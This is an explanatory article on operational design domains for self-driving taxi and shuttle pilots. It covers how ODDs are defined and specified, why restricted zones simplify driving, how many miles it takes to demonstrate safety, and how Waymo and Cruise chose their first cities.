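# Operational design domains for self-driving taxi pilots: how restricted zones, campuses and bases are chosen, and what they prove

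## What is an operational design domain, and how is one written down?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that developers design a self-driving system to work in, including the location, road types, speeds, weather, hours and traffic. Robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that carry passengers on demand, all work inside an ODD. So do low-speed shuttles, which are small automated vehicles that run between fixed stops, usually at less than 25 mph. Developers tend to start with a narrow ODD, such as a few square miles of one city, a campus or a military base, and widen it as they gain confidence. The term began in engineering standards and now also appears in law. California, for example, requires companies that want to run cars without drivers to describe their ODD to the state.

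Most definitions of an operational design domain (ODD) come from SAE International's engineering vocabulary, *J3016* (2018). It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, only in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts in daytime by one set route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. A 2021 edition kept the definition, and the international standard ISO 34501 repeats it almost word for word.

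An ODD records the conditions in which the developers intended the vehicle to drive, but it is not evidence that the vehicle drives safely in them. Under guidance from the University of York, developers must still show that the vehicle operates safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show enough of this, the guidance suggests restricting the conditions further, which is often why an ODD is small.

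### The system that does the driving

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving within the ODD. Engineers usually describe it in four parts. Localisation works out the vehicle's exact position, often by matching sensor data to a stored map. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to identify what is around the vehicle, such as cyclists, parked vans and red lights. Prediction estimates where other road users will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, which the steering, motor and brakes carry out. Some newer systems train one neural network to do several of these jobs together, but the four names still help describe which job a given restriction makes easier.

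SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and only the top two matter much here. A Level 4 system does all the driving inside its ODD. If something breaks, or the vehicle is about to leave the ODD, the system brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, without relying on anyone to take over. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that develops a fault in a city centre, puts on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. A Level 5 system can do the same with no ODD limit, on any road that a human driver could manage.

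Robotaxis are Level 4, but the levels describe only who does which part of the driving, not how hard the driving is. A shuttle circling a car park at 10 mph and a taxi covering a whole metropolitan area at motorway speed can both be Level 4, so one needs the ODD to tell them apart.

### What goes on the list

For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked on automated driving at suppliers, carmakers, a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. All of them accepted SAE's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) but said the industry lacked a standard format for writing one down. They also disagreed on where to begin. One started with the vehicle's intended use and looked for the conditions it would meet, while another started with a draft ODD and adjusted both it and the intended uses until they matched. Assumptions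 about the vehicle's surroundings often went unrecorded.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard numbered 34503, supplies a common list under three headings:

- **Scenery** is whatever stays in one place: zones, roads and their lanes, signs, edges and surfaces, junctions, tunnels and other structures, roadworks. A traffic light or a drawbridge counts as scenery even though its state changes.
- **Environmental conditions** are temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air and light. Data connections also go here.
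- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

Under the standard, a broad term includes everything beneath it, so a developer who writes "rain" includes cloudbursts as well as drizzle. Entries can also depend on one another. For example, a vehicle's top speed might be 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Entries can include durations too, such as a limit of two minutes of heavy rain.

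ODDs are hard to rank from small to large because one can be broader than another in some respects and narrower in others. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the industry standards association ASAM, contrasts a shuttle on set urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a system for dry, divided motorways. The motorway system covers more ground at higher speed, but the shuttle has to cope with people on foot.

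### The ODD as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts the relations between these ideas into set notation, and the notation helps, because people use "ODD" for several different things. Start with the operational domain (OD), meaning the roads, weather and traffic that exist. Each attribute of the world has a range of possible values, and the OD is every combination of them:

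OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

where D₁ is the range of the first attribute, and so on. In Shakeri's example the type of road can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent. That gives six combinations. A specification is a list of statements about the attributes, joined by "and". The ODD is the part of the OD for which all the statements are true:

ODD = {x in OD : the specification is true of x}

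If the statements are "the road is a motorway" and "no pedestrians are present", only one of the six combinations satisfies both. Adding speed, which varies continuously, makes the ODD an infinite set, though the document describing it is still only three lines long. Shakeri therefore distinguishes the ODD, which is the set of conditions itself, from the ODD specification, which is a text that can describe those conditions wrongly. Even this small example contains such an error, since the prose allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h but the formula requires speeds below 60.

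While the vehicle drives, its sensors measure one combination of values at a time, called the current operational domain. The vehicle is inside its ODD as long as that combination satisfies the specification.

An ODD is hard to use unless it states how to treat attributes it does not mention. Shakeri uses a permissive assumption, so if the specification does not mention road types, every road type is allowed. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses a restrictive one, under which only what the developer lists is allowed. If a specification does not mention hail, the vehicle may drive through it under the permissive assumption but not under the restrictive one. ISO's rule for zones is closer to the permissive assumption, since everything inside a listed zone belongs to the ODD unless the author excludes it.

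Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO headings as computer code, so that software can check an ODD before anyone tests against it. Their template caps a lane's speed limit at 30, and when they entered 31, the program did not produce the ODD. This check catches contradictions but does not show whether 30 is a sensible limit.

### Four areas that are easy to confuse

A geofence is a digital boundary on the map that the vehicle may not cross. ISO classifies geofences as a type of zone, and zones as a type of scenery, so a geofence is a small part of an ODD description. A car can be inside its geofence but outside its ODD, for example during a storm.

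The target operational domain is ISO's term for the actual conditions where a company plans to run its vehicles, which may differ from those the developers designed for. ISO's account of how this domain relates to the ODD is a little confusing. It says that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, but a few lines later it says that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target domain. The first statement probably describes what happens, and the second what should happen. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur in a real place, so the vehicle needs a way to stop safely when it meets conditions outside its ODD.

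The area where the authorities permit driving can be larger than the area where a customer can get a ride, so a map of permissions can make a service look much bigger than it is. Engadget's *Waymo gets California DMV's approval to test robotaxis in more areas* described a permitted area for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, that covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California down to the Mexican border. At that point, Waymo had announced no timeline for bringing cars to the added areas, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

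### California's entries in March 2025

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes what it has approved, and its table updated on March 17, 2025, shows how differently companies had drawn their limits (California DMV, 2025). These are some of the entries for testing without a safety operator, the person in the vehicle who watches the system and can take over.

| Company | Place | Hours | Speed | Weather |
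|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Part of South of Market, San Francisco | All | 45 mph | Clear, light rain and fog |
| Zoox | Foster City | All | 40 mph | Clear, light rain and fog |
| Apollo | Five districts of San Francisco | All | 35 mph | Clear, light rain and fog |
| Apollo | Sunnyvale, north of El Camino Real | 9 am to 9 pm | 45 mph | Clear, light rain and fog |
| WeRide | San Jose and Santa Clara | Daytime | 50 mph | Clear, cloudy, light rain |
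| Waymo | All or part of four counties | All | All speeds | All rain, fog and other conditions |

For Zoox's San Francisco area, the table lists four streets, Mission, 5th, Brannan and 15th, which are presumably its edges. Waymo's entry lists Santa Clara, San Mateo, San Francisco and Los Angeles counties and dozens of cities within them. Waymo also had approval on the same terms for deployment, the stage after testing. Apollo could drive faster in Sunnyvale than in San Francisco, but for fewer hours. Nuro, which makes delivery robots, had approval for its R2 model at 25 to 35 mph in ten towns and for its R3 at 45 mph in four of them.

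The table puts location in one column and "ODD characteristics" in another, as if location were separate from the ODD. In 2024, the ODD definition in the California Code of Regulations listed geographic area first. The 2026 definition, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, follows SAE's wording closely but leaves out the word "geographical". The omission may matter little, since the list is expressly open-ended.

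### An ODD for two square miles

Suppose a company plans a robotaxi pilot in two square miles of an inland town. Its ODD, organized under the ISO headings, might read as follows.

| Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Zone | Everything inside the mapped boundary, except the street outside the primary school from 8 to 9 am and 3 to 4 pm |
| Drivable area | Paved local roads with visible lane markings and a speed limit of 30 mph or less |
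| Junctions | Crossroads with signals or all-way stops; no roundabouts |
| Special structures | No tunnels or railway crossings |
| Temporary structures | Roadworks that leave the vehicle's own lane open |
| Weather | Dry or light rain; no snow; above 3 °C |
| Particulates | Visibility of at least 200 metres in fog, smoke or dust |
| Illumination | Daylight, or working street lamps after dark |
| Connectivity | A working data link to the control room |
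| Other road users | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists, pedestrians; no trams |
| The vehicle itself | Up to 30 mph on a dry road, 20 mph in rain |

The geofence takes up one of the eleven rows. The company can check the boundary, the junctions and the tunnels before the first trip, and these will mostly stay the same. Most of the entries from the roadworks down can change while a passenger is on board.

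Several of the California entries use the term "light rain" without giving a figure. ISO's example puts light rain at under 2.5 mm an hour, while iHydro Sarawak (2026), the public rainfall service of the Malaysian state of Sarawak, puts it at 0.5 to 10 mm an hour. At 6 mm an hour, a pilot limited to light rain would be inside its ODD on Sarawak's scale but well outside it on ISO's.

The rain limit needs a measurement period as well as a scale. If 2 mm falls in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly total is light, but for those five minutes the cameras had to see through rain falling at 24 mm an hour. A gauge at an airport ten miles away may have recorded none of it. The speed entry is also incomplete, because it covers dry roads and rain but gives no limit for a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped.

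A tighter version would be "rainfall below 2.5 mm an hour, measured within the zone and averaged over two minutes; 20 mph whenever the road surface is wet". Someone can test a vehicle against that. It also requires the company to measure rain every two minutes, using either a sensor on the car or a person who watches a gauge and can call the cars in. ISO allows the second method during trials, when a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring.

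## Why does a smaller, simpler area make self-driving easier?

Each limit in an ODD makes some part of the driving easier. A small zone mainly helps localisation, a fixed route helps planning, and limits on weather and speed help perception. All of them shorten the list of situations a developer has to test. A company with a narrow ODD can also reach the market sooner than one "trying to do everything everywhere", according to the industry analyst Jeremy Carlson in Mobility Engineering's 2020 article *Building Geofences to Speed AV Adoption*.

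### What each restriction removes

Many robotaxis locate themselves using a high-definition map, which is built in advance and shows lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in detail. Streets change, so someone has to keep the map up to date, which is much easier for a small zone. If the imagined two-square-mile pilot contains 40 miles of street, one mapping car averaging 15 mph could drive all of them in both directions in under six hours, so the company could re-map the zone every night. For a metropolitan area with 10,000 miles of street, the same job would take one car more than 1,300 hours. Carlson said map companies used to boast about how many miles they covered, until customers asked for fresher data on smaller regions.

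A good map helps perception too. If it gives the position of each traffic light, the software can search one patch of the camera image instead of all of it.

Sensors work better in fair weather, because rain and fog weaken the returns from laser scanners and blur camera images, and snow hides lane markings. Engineers have partial remedies. Guillaume Devauchelle of the parts supplier Valeo told Mobility Engineering about software that detects a drop of water on a lens, so that the car can disregard that camera and rely on the others. Valeo was also working on lens washers, which have to use very little water so that the car doesn't need to carry litres of it. A company that runs its pilot only in dry weather can postpone most of this work.

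Prediction is easier with fewer kinds of road user and fewer local customs. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, the safety engineers Koopman and Fratrik (2019) mention blue stop signs, traffic lights mounted sideways and the chairs some people leave in the road to reserve a parking space. A developer working in one town has to deal only with that town's customs.

A fixed route removes most of the routing and many of the turns. At an ordinary crossroads, a car can arrive from four directions and leave by any of three others, which makes 12 possible movements. A zone with 50 crossroads has 600, and a taxi that goes wherever passengers ask may have to make any of them. A shuttle on a loop through 20 of those crossroads makes only 20, one at each. The developer can also choose the loop so that the shuttle never turns across oncoming traffic.

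But a vehicle with only one route has few options when something blocks its way. Torsten Gollewski of the parts maker ZF gave the example of a delivery truck parked at a bus stop. A shuttle allowed to pick people up only at official stops might wait in the road until the truck leaves, holding up everyone behind it.

### Speed and stopping distance

Low speed probably helps more than any other single restriction, because stopping distance grows faster than speed:

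d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which the vehicle slows. The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance. The table uses a half-second delay and a braking rate of 5 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Time to stop |
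|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6 m | 12 m | 18 m | 2.7 s |
| 45 mph | 10 m | 40 m | 51 m | 4.5 s |
| 65 mph | 15 m | 84 m | 99 m | 6.3 s |

Going from 25 to 65 mph multiplies the speed by 2.6 and the stopping distance by about 5.5, from roughly 18 metres to 99. At that distance, the software has to tell whether an object is a person, a plastic bag or a shadow. A pedestrian 99 metres away covers about one thirtieth as much of a camera image as the same pedestrian at 18 metres, and the number of laser scanner returns falls similarly. The system also has to predict what people will do while the car stops, which takes about three seconds at 25 mph and more than six at 65 mph.

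These are minimum distances. If a wet road cuts the braking rate to 3 m/s², the totals rise to 26, 78 and 155 metres. A car that can recognise objects no more than 51 metres ahead would then have to slow from 45 mph to about 36 mph, and further if the rain also shortens the range of its sensors. This is a good reason to make speed limits depend on the weather, as ISO's format allows.

Capping a vehicle's speed doesn't slow the traffic around it. Suppose a shuttle needs five seconds to turn across a road where cars travel at 45 mph. An oncoming car covers 100 metres in that time, so the shuttle needs about as much sensor range as a car doing 65 mph, even if the shuttle never exceeds 15 mph. The imagined ODD excludes roads with a speed limit above 30 mph, which reduces that distance to 67 metres.

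Low speed also helps when longer sensor range would not. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, no sensor on the car could have detected them earlier. With the same half-second delay and firm braking, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 17 mph or less.

### Fewer situations to test, and more practice at each

With ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement through the design to a test. Koopman and Fratrik point out that they can't do this with machine learning, because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Developers therefore have to at least make sure that their training and test data cover every relevant condition.

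A narrow operational design domain (ODD) greatly reduces the number of combinations of conditions a self-driving car must handle. Suppose six attributes matter, such as road type and lighting, and each can take four values. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. If the ODD allows only two values of each, 2⁶ = 64 remain.

Test cars also pass the same places more often in a smaller area. Twenty cars that each drive 150 miles a day cover 3,000 miles in total. On 40 miles of street, that is about 37 passes a day in each direction, while on 10,000 miles it is about one a week. The company working on 40 miles soon has recordings of every junction at rush hour, in low sun and on the morning when residents put their bins out. If a car handles a junction badly, engineers can change the software and try the same junction again the next day. The results are specific to that zone, though, so anyone who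 wants a failure rate for another area has to reweight them first.

### How many miles would prove it safe?

A small area helps much less with measuring how often the system causes rare, serious harm. Suppose such events happen at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the company has to drive so far that a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

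e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. Showing that a system is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. At the time of the report, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The report concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release and would need other evidence, such as simulation.

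The national rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has since fallen. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which requires 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which requires 294 million miles. The full-year figure may be higher, as it was in 2025, when the first-half rate was 1.05.

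States with lower death rates require more miles, and the differences between states are large. The rates are NHTSA's estimates for 2025, and the last column is 3/r.

| State | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 0.47 | 638 million |
| Massachusetts | 0.57 | 526 million |
| California | 1.11 | 270 million |
| Arizona | 1.50 | 200 million |
| New Mexico | 1.59 | 189 million |

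A company therefore needs to drive more than three times as many miles in Rhode Island as in New Mexico to show that it matches local drivers. Choosing quiet streets with low speed limits also increases the miles needed. The company's cars are less likely to kill someone there, but so are human drivers, so the company has a lower human rate to beat. Kalra and Paddock used national figures because they were considering a car that could drive anywhere, and they noted that the benchmark has to change for more limited systems.

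A very small zone may have too few deaths to give a reliable local death rate for human drivers. If people drive 50 million miles a year in the two-square-mile town, the national rate implies about one death every two years. The pilot's 20 cars would drive about 1.1 million miles a year, so they would need about 250 years to reach 273 million miles.

More frequent events are easier to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet must drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that it matches the national human rates. The pilot could drive the first distance in about three and a half years and the second in about a year and a half. It is unlikely to avoid every crash, since other drivers will sometimes hit its cars, but larger fleets have made comparisons with human crash rates practical. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes one that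 covered 7.1 million Waymo miles without a human driver. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and the rate of crashes reported to the police was 55% lower. A later comparison covered 56.7 million miles, only about a fifth of what the 3/r rule requires for deaths.

The rule also assumes that nobody dies. If one death occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and at the 2025 rate the company needs about 430 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimates, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a different method for zero to ten fatal crashes. For a system 80% safer than people, RAND's approximate formula gives about 78 million miles at 95% confidence, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275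 million. The 275 million figure comes from an exact formula, so the criticism does not affect it. The approximation also matters little at billions of miles, where dozens of deaths would occur.

### The safety-engineering case for restriction

Because mileage cannot settle the question before launch, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, say that an ODD keeps this argument to a manageable size, since the developer has to show safety only inside it. The argument fails if the vehicle strays outside, so they also give four strategies for keeping it in. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish project that produced the paper, describes them:

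- The developer builds the limit into the vehicle, as with a top speed.
- The system checks the condition before it accepts a trip.
- The developer settles the condition in advance.
- The vehicle measures the condition with its sensors as it drives.

A small zone makes self-driving easier because the company can deal with more of the driving conditions in advance and leave fewer to the car's sensors. In the two-square-mile pilot, the company could draw the boundary to exclude tunnels and check the forecast before each trip, though the car would still have to detect heavy rain.

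*A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, 2024) starts with everything the vehicle could encounter and excludes whatever is unsafe for it.

An ODD can also shrink during a trip. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, proposed a system that narrows the permitted conditions when part of the vehicle fails. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes how health monitors check the vehicle's components and a manager program uses their reports to work out the current restrictions. Another program checks whether the vehicle is within those restrictions, and a supervisor then selects a mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

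Such a restriction might be a speed cap calculated from the stopping-distance formula. Suppose a car that normally drives at 45 mph loses its long-range sensor and can now recognise objects only 30 metres ahead. It can stop within 30 metres from 15 m/s, or about 34 mph, so the manager could cap the speed a little below that and let the car finish its trip. Without this reduced mode, the car would have to stop altogether or carry on too fast for its remaining sensors. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, describes a working version for the university's research vehicle. It is a proof of concept, so it provides little evidence of how many crashes the method would prevent.

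### The number of combinations

In a post announcing his paper with Fratrik, Koopman wrote that validating self-driving cars takes "so, so much more" than geofencing, which means drawing a boundary on a map. He and Fratrik divide what a developer has to check into four lists: the conditions in the ODD, the objects and events the vehicle may meet, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may develop. Any item on one list can occur together with any item on the others, so the developer has to rule out each combination or show that the vehicle can handle it.

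The number of possible combinations grows quickly even for a modest ODD. Suppose it leaves 10 kinds of condition, 20 kinds of object or event, 10 manoeuvres and 10 faults. Taking one from each list gives 20,000 combinations, such as a left turn in light rain, with mud on a camera, while a passer-by directs traffic. Two of these objects or events often occur at once on real streets. There are 190 ways to pick two from 20, which gives 190,000 combinations. Koopman and Fratrik warn that a combination can be dangerous even if the developer has dealt with each of its parts separately.

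Most of these combinations are unlikely, but they still matter because a large fleet drives so many miles. If an event happens once in a million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 80 years. The pilot's 20 cars would encounter it about once in 11 months, and a fleet of 3,000 such cars would encounter it every two or three days. So a company can run a small pilot for months without encountering a problem that will come up every week once the service grows.

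Koopman and Fratrik concede that many vehicles with a limited ODD don't need to handle a good part of the lists. A restriction can remove most of the combinations and still leave far more than anyone could test one by one.

Warg, from the Swedish project, agrees that listing every situation is intractable but argues that it is unnecessary, because a developer can set limits on harm instead. The developer first sets a maximum acceptable frequency for each level of severity, from minor damage to death. It then sorts all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and gives each type its own limit. The list of types can be complete even though nobody could list all the situations that lead to a collision. But the developer still needs evidence that the vehicle stays below each limit, and for deaths the 3/r rule makes that evidence very slow to collect on the road.

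### What no boundary removes

A geofence keeps the car away from difficult places, but difficult events can still happen inside it. The University of York's guidance calls the setting of automated driving an "open context", meaning nobody can fully specify it at design time.

Emergency scenes are one example, since any inhabited area will sometimes have a fire or a crash. Devauchelle described a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A human driver understands at once, but an ADS has to recognise the officer's authority, read the gesture, and break a rule it follows everywhere else. Koopman and Fratrik add that members of the public, who have no uniform to recognise, sometimes direct traffic too.

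Roadworks make the map wrong. If a company re-maps its zone every night and a crew closes a lane at nine in the morning, the map may be out of date for the rest of the day. Cars can report the change to one another, but the first car to reach it has to rely on its sensors alone. The imagined ODD permits roadworks that leave the car's own lane open, so the car also has to judge whether its lane is open.

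People can still behave unpredictably in a restricted area. Koopman and Fratrik list people who step into the road in defiance of traffic, people who attack the vehicle, and children and drunk adults who may not follow the rules. A private campus can keep out most cars but still has pedestrians, some of whom will probably test whether the shuttle stops.

Weather is less likely to change during a trip in a small zone, because a two-mile ride at 20 mph lasts only six minutes. A dispatcher can also stop sending out cars when a storm approaches. But a cloudburst can still arrive mid-ride, and water can stay on the road after the rain has passed, which has caused incidents for robotaxi services. In either case, the car has to find a safe place to stop in conditions that its ODD excludes, so its developer has to test at least that maneuver in heavier rain than the ODD allows.

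## How do developers choose a first city and a first zone within it?

Developers look for a city where their system can already handle most of the driving and enough people will pay for rides. These aims often conflict. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* points out that driving people from quiet residential streets to big-box stores brings in little business, because most of them take their own cars. People do pay for rides in city centres, at airports and around college campuses, but those are crowded and chaotic places to drive. In Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities*, Philipp Kampshoff of the consultancy McKinsey called downtown Manhattan probably the hardest ODD in the United States and one of the most profitable for whoever solves it.

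### What developers look for

Toews, an investor who used to work on strategy at Zoox, lists six criteria in *How AV companies are picking their U.S. launch markets*: market size, city layout, state regulation, climate, the electricity grid and competition. Ellie Casson, then Waymo's head of city policy, gave a similar list in StateScoop's *How autonomous-vehicle companies and cities have learned to work together*: terrain, climate, how residents might respond and how much money Waymo could make. Neither said how much each criterion counts.

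**Weather.** Toews expected the first services to appear where there is no snow and little rain, and gave Phoenix, Las Vegas and Miami as examples of good climates. Miami is an odd choice, since it gets more than 60 inches of rain a year, against about seven in Phoenix. A dry climate makes driving easier and lets the service run with fewer interruptions. If an ODD excludes heavy rain, a company in a wet city has to take its cars off the road when more people want a taxi. But a company in a dry city gets little practice in rain.

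**Streets.** Toews favours simple layouts such as the flat grid of Las Vegas. MITRE's *Driving Change* (2024), a guide for cities from an American non-profit research organisation, adds clear, reflective lane markings, buffers between the road and the pavement, and marked pick-up points. It found that developers often struggle to learn a city's driving habits from a distance, so they send people to observe them.

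**Speed limits.** Low limits shorten stopping distances, but developers don't always look for them. According to Tech Brew, Waymo wanted its first city to be fairly challenging but not impossible, and saw the medium-high speed limits around Phoenix as an advantage.

**Demand.** Density matters as well as population, since a car in a dense area drives fewer empty miles between passengers. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, told investors in July 2023 that San Francisco could take "several thousand" of Cruise's cars. Mission Local put that at perhaps ten times the number already on the streets. In Las Vegas, much of the demand comes from visitors. The city's airport served nearly 55 million passengers in 2025, according to a Zoox statement in CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026).

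**Law.** Toews described Arizona and Florida as extremely permissive, California as more demanding and New York as "downright hostile". Many states also bar local governments from regulating self-driving cars. MITRE says robotaxi companies may hesitate to enter a city that can make its own rules and wants data and a slow approach to driverless operation. Cities told MITRE that they felt left out. The Conversation similarly complains that states removed barriers to early testing and gave cities and residents little say.

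**Depots and engineers.** Self-driving taxis need a depot where staff can charge, clean and repair them. Waymo's base in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, was a 39,000-square-foot warehouse, according to the City of Chandler's *A Stroll Down Chandler's AV Lane*. In 2018 the company doubled the size of its operations centre there, according to its post *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018). The depot's location matters more once nobody is at the wheel, because the roads between the depot and the first passenger have to be inside the ODD unless staff drive the car there. Staff can't drive a Zoox robotaxi, because it has no steering wheel.

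**Public reception.** Chandler advertised itself as a home for self-driving cars, and its officials are still proud of having welcomed them. National opinion is less favorable. In a Pew survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2026), 7% of American adults said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, and another 16% said somewhat comfortable. A national poll doesn't help a company choose between cities, though, and developers have published little about how they measure local opinion.

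Most of this evidence comes from companies and their former staff explaining choices they had already made. It is better evidence of what they considered than of why they made those choices.

### Easy first: Waymo in Chandler

In 2016, Chris Ludwick and colleagues from Waymo spent eight hours driving around the Phoenix area, taking notes on roadworks, roundabouts and road laws. They had already spent weeks considering and visiting other places. Tech Brew reports that they chose Phoenix for its "perfect sweet spot of difficulty". It had a friendly regulator, a growing population and no snow or ice. It also had new roads and fewer pedestrians and cyclists than older American cities.

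But Phoenix also had difficult roads. Almost every major road had a speed limit of 35 to 45 mph, often with three lanes in each direction, and the cars had to turn left across all three without a green arrow. Waymo therefore needed long sensor range from the start to turn across such fast traffic. Ludwick said choosing Phoenix let the company solve some of the hardest problems but "not have to solve everything in order to get to a commercial service".

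The zone was large for a first one. In April 2017 Waymo invited members of the public to ride in an area about twice the size of San Francisco, or a little under 100 square miles (Waymo, 2017). Later that year it began driving with nobody at the wheel in a 100-square-mile area, though an employee still sat in the back, according to a press report that Consumer Watchdog reposted as *Look, Ma, No Driver! Waymo Robot Cars In Arizona Go Fully Autonomous*. Fortune (2017) reported that the company planned to expand that area to about 600 square miles.

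Progress was slower than that plan suggests. Waymo opened a public service with safety operators on board in December 2018, but did not open driverless rides to everyone with the app until October 2020. The driverless area covered 50 square miles in parts of Chandler, Tempe, Mesa and Gilbert, inside a test zone of about 100 square miles (Tech Brew, 2021). So after three years, the company had opened half of its original test area to driverless public rides, and one twelfth of the area it had planned to reach. Even on streets chosen for their moderate difficulty, removing the safety operator took far longer than mapping the roads.

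### Hard first: Cruise in San Francisco

Vogt argued in an October 2017 post, quoted in DeBord's *GM is testing its autonomous cars in one of the most challenging cities*, that starting in the suburbs would create more work than it saved. He wrote that Cruise's cars met difficult situations "up to 46 times more often" in San Francisco than in other places where companies tested. Starting in the suburbs might make sense if dense areas were only 20% harder, he wrote, but the gap was so much larger that he believed suburban software would need a "complete tear-up" before it could work in a city centre.

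A safety report from General Motors gives the event rates behind this argument. They are counts per 1,000 miles of automated driving.

| Event | San Francisco | Phoenix suburbs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1,462 | 919 | 1.6 |
| Lane change | 772 | 143 | 5.4 |
| Roadworks blocking the lane | 184 | 10 | 19.1 |
| Passing by using the opposite lane | 422 | 17 | 24.3 |
| Finding a way through roadworks | 152 | 4 | 39.4 |
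| Emergency vehicle | 270 | 6 | 46.6 |

Both the post and the report came from an interested party, Cruise, which had staked its business on San Francisco while its main rival was preparing to launch in Phoenix. Vogt's "46 times" is also the highest of the six ratios, and the lowest is 1.6.

The figures do support the claim that a developer can learn to handle some situations faster in San Francisco. Cruise would have to drive about 3,700 miles there to record 1,000 encounters with emergency vehicles, but roughly 170,000 miles in the Phoenix suburbs. For left turns, the choice of city hardly matters. Counting by the mile somewhat exaggerates San Francisco's advantage, because city traffic is slower and companies pay safety operators by the hour. If cars average 10 mph in San Francisco and 25 mph in the suburbs, 46.6 times as many encounters per mile is about 19 times as many per hour.

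How often something happens is also different from how dangerous the driving is. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.04 in Phoenix, a ratio of about four. For crashes that set off an airbag, the ratio is only 1.6, probably because traffic in San Francisco is slower. In a ranking of 11 large cities by crashes recorded on dashboard cameras, San Francisco had the second-highest rate and Phoenix the lowest. Streetsblog California (2022) warned that Phoenix's low rate probably reflects its many highway-style roads more than safe driving.

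Official test figures didn't show which strategy was working. California made companies report disengagements, events in which automated driving stops or a person takes over. Claims Journal (2018) gives the 2017 rates as 0.18 per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.8 for GM. But GM was testing in San Francisco, and Waymo began testing there only after the reporting period ended. If San Francisco's streets cause more than about 4.4 times as many disengagements per mile as the streets where Waymo tested, GM's system was better. GM's rate had fallen from about 18 the year before, which fits Vogt's claim that systems learn quickly on hard streets, although an early system tends to improve quickly anywhere.

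The strategy still included restrictions. GM said its cars would stay strictly within the mapped area and would drive in bad weather only when it was light to moderate. It also said that before operating driverless in a city with six-way stops, the cars would have to get through such junctions many times in all the traffic, light and weather conditions it expected there.

More people also see a robotaxi's mistakes in a dense city. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had written 55 reports about Cruise and Waymo robotaxis, and its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told Mission Local that it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". By September, Cruise had halved its fleet there at the DMV's request, and Vogt called the city "one of the most challenging markets in the country", according to Mission Local (2023). GM has since closed Cruise.

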